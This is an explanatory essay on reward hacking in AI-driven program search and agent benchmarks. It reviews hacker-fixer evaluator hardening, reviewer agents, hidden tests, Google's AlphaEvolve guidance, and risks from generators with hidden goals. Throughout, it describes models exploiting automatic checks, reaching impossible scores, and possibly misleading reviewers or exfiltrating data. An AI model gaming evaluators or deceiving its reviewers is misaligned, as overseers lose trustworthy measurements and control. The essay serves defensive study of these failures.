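People usually fix an evaluator after a search has exploited it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tried to find the flaws first. They gave three leading language models 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents, and told them to pass each task's automatic check without doing the task. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), even though they could not read the checks' code.

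The proposed remedy is a loop of three agents. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the evaluator to block it, and a solver does the task honestly to check that the new evaluator still accepts real solutions. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. In the main version, the hacker can read the evaluator's code, and fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

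Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the results against a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. KernelBench tasks involve writing fast code for graphics processors, and Terminal Bench contains varied command-line tasks.

| Test with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| KernelBench: attacks using published exploits that succeeded | 62% | 0% |
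| KernelBench: attacks without hints that succeeded | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest solutions accepted | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks using published exploits that succeeded | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks without hints that succeeded | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

On KernelBench, the loop's final evaluator blocked all the test attacks, but it also rejected every honest solution. Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save compute. That solution didn't submit code by the standard method, so the fixer could block the method without failing the check. The researchers then had the fixer relax the two repairs responsible, after which the evaluator accepted honest solutions again and still blocked every test attack.

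They also wrote the KernelBench test attacks only once and scored the same attacks against each version of the evaluator. The 0% success rate therefore shows that the repairs stop attacks the model designed without feedback from the repaired evaluator. Even for such attacks, zero successes in the 49 attempts without hints is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

On Terminal Bench, the loop more than halved the success rate of attacks without hints, but the evaluators became more likely to reject good work. Changing the check can't fix some of the remaining flaws, because the check doesn't have access to the information it would need. Human-designed exploits were also harder to stop than those the models invented.

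### Reviewing the candidates

A system can have a second model check each program for exploits instead of repairing the evaluator. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes this safeguard in Vesper, a search system that uses coding agents to generate candidates. A separate agent reads every candidate that the evaluator accepts, and Vesper doesn't use a candidate as a parent if this agent judges it to be an exploit.

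Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles, with two runs per condition. When the generator used the stronger of two models, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of candidates in one condition and 16.6% in another. When the generator used the smaller model, the reviewer flagged none. These rates include any mistakes by the reviewer, which always used the smaller model. Still, without a reviewer, only the stronger model's runs produced impossible scores above 10 billion, which supports the view that the stronger model exploited the evaluator more.

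Ishibashi and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results. The best valid score was 2.63599 in both conditions without a reviewer, while the two conditions with a reviewer reached 2.63599 and 2.63110. In the conditions without a reviewer, the researchers discarded scores above 3 before reporting the best result.

That simple rule is sound because the circles' areas can't add up to more than the area of the square, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. It would still miss an exploit that scored 2.64, just above the record. A reviewer could be most useful for catching exploits like that, but Vesper's results don't show whether its reviewer would.

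Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, compared ways of detecting exploits in agents' solutions to 154 hard programming problems. The agents could read and change the tests in their folder. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and had language models judge the finished programs. They then examined the suspicious cases themselves.

The hidden tests added little to what the judges found. Across three agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were exploits, three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other programs with such shortcuts passed the hidden tests too.

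The best judges made no mistakes on problems with clear instructions, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. That is encouraging, but the comparison contained only 12 real exploits. On the nine problems whose tests contradicted or went beyond the instructions, GPT-5 missed two exploits and raised two false alarms. Gabor and colleagues also note that other researchers have had less success with judges on larger programs.

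Hidden tests are still useful against overfitting, but they are much weaker at catching violations of a condition that the evaluator never checks. A scheduler that leaves out most of its transactions will finish quickly on new workloads too, and a memory policy that keeps the whole cache will answer new questions well. CacheCraft's stricter output checks addressed the cache problem directly by counting the tokens each policy kept.

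### Google's guidance

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends several of these methods to AlphaEvolve's customers. It tells them to reject programs that use certain risky commands, confirm that code outside the editable part hasn't changed, and keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see. It also suggests running each program twice on the same input and treating suspiciously fast programs as likely to contain memorised answers. These precautions are sensible, but the guidance gives no evidence of how well they work.

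Google Cloud's advice to use fixed random seeds involves a trade-off. Fixed seeds reduce the optimiser's curse by giving every candidate the same random test conditions, but they also make it easier to fit candidates to the test. The repaired KernelBench evaluator uses unpredictable seeds for that reason. Developers could use fixed seeds during the search and new ones to check the winner, which is consistent with Google's advice to validate winners on data that the search hasn't used.

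Partial credit involves another trade-off. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, so that the search can build on it, and a score of −10,000 or lower for programs that fail basic checks. It also advises turning strict requirements into penalties that grow with the size of the violation. Partial credit and graded penalties help the search reach a valid solution, but a program that violates a requirement may still outscore a valid one if its gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

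In the transaction-scheduling task, AdaEvolve's exploit scored 21,277 and left out 297 transactions, while the best program from EvoX scored 4,386 and left out none. With a penalty of 50 points for each missing transaction, the exploit would still win with 6,427. A penalty of 60 would reduce its score to 3,457, below that of EvoX's program. Google's guidance for this risk is to raise the penalty substantially. Rejecting incomplete schedules avoids having to find a large enough penalty, but gives no credit to a program that is almost correct.

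### Whether search will exploit the new check

A search can exploit an added check just as it exploited the original score. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, and a reviewer inside the loop misses a tenth of exploits, so one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit that passes. In a search of 10,000 independent candidates, the reviewer cuts the chance that at least one exploit gets through from 63% to 9.5%. A search of 100,000 brings the chance back to 63%, so the reviewer allows ten times as much search at the same risk.

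If the reviewer instead examines only the final winner, it misses at most a tenth of the exploits that win, so the risk of accepting an exploit never exceeds 10%, however long the search runs. However, a long search will often end with its winner rejected, leaving nothing to use. If someone keeps restarting the search until a winner passes, the process is again selecting for candidates that pass review.

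Both calculations assume that candidates are independent and that the search doesn't learn what the reviewer misses. The results can be worse than calculated with an evolutionary loop, because it stores the first exploit that passes review and builds on it. Ofria's digital organisms similarly evolved to get past a revised test.

The hacker-fixer study provides the most direct evidence. The hacker inside the KernelBench loop could read each repaired evaluator, and it was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped after 14 rounds. More attempts helped attackers against the repaired Terminal Bench evaluators. Without hints, single attacks succeeded 17% of the time, but at least one of three attempts succeeded on 30% of the tasks. These agents were told to find exploits, so an ordinary generator would probably find them less often per attempt. However, a search gives the generator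 many more attempts.

Hiding the evaluator's code can slow this process. When the in-loop hacker couldn't read the code, it ran out of exploits after two to five rounds. But the resulting evaluators were weaker, and 52% of the attacks based on published exploits still succeeded against those produced without code access or shared repairs. So it makes sense to let a tester read the evaluator's code but hide it from the generator.

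Some flaws can be fixed permanently. If a check proves that a cap set has no three points in a line, a candidate cannot exploit that condition. But the checking code must still run somewhere safe, because exact mathematics does not help much if a candidate can interfere with the program that does the calculation. Oved and colleagues found no exploits in 120 circle-packing runs, yet Vesper's agents, which could work freely with files, reached impossible scores on a version of the same problem.

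### When the generator has goals of its own

Most of these safeguards correct a bad score or limit its effect. They could fail in a different way if the generator pursued a goal of its own, because it might not need to exploit the scoring to do so. Suppose a generator wrote schedulers that really were fast but also sent data to an outside computer. Their scores would be accurate, tests on hidden workloads would confirm them, and the search would keep the programs.

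A quantiliser would not help much either. Its guarantee depends on a trustworthy base distribution, which in program search comes from the generator. If half of the generator's programs contained the hidden function, a random choice from the top 1% would probably contain it too. Stopping the search early has the same limitation.

A reviewer can look for unwanted behaviour that doesn't affect the score, but a capable generator might write code to mislead the reviewer. Gabor and colleagues observe that hidden tests are less vulnerable than a model judge is to instructions planted in the text it reads. In its logic-puzzle programs, AlphaEvolve has already found wording that changes how another model behaves. Using a different model as the reviewer may help if it doesn't share the generator's blind spots or goals.

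The hacker-fixer loop covers part of this problem because its attackers deliberately exploit the evaluator. But they do so to get a high score, so the loop provides little evidence about a generator with a different goal. That evidence would have to come from the generator's behaviour outside the search, or from changes in what it writes when it predicts that nobody will check.

Limits on what a program can do work regardless of why it behaves as it does. A scheduler without network access, for example, can't send data anywhere. These limits are harder to keep when the generator is an agent like AVO's, which needs to run commands and edit files to do its work. Restricting the finished program doesn't restrict the agent during the search, so the agent's access needs limits too.
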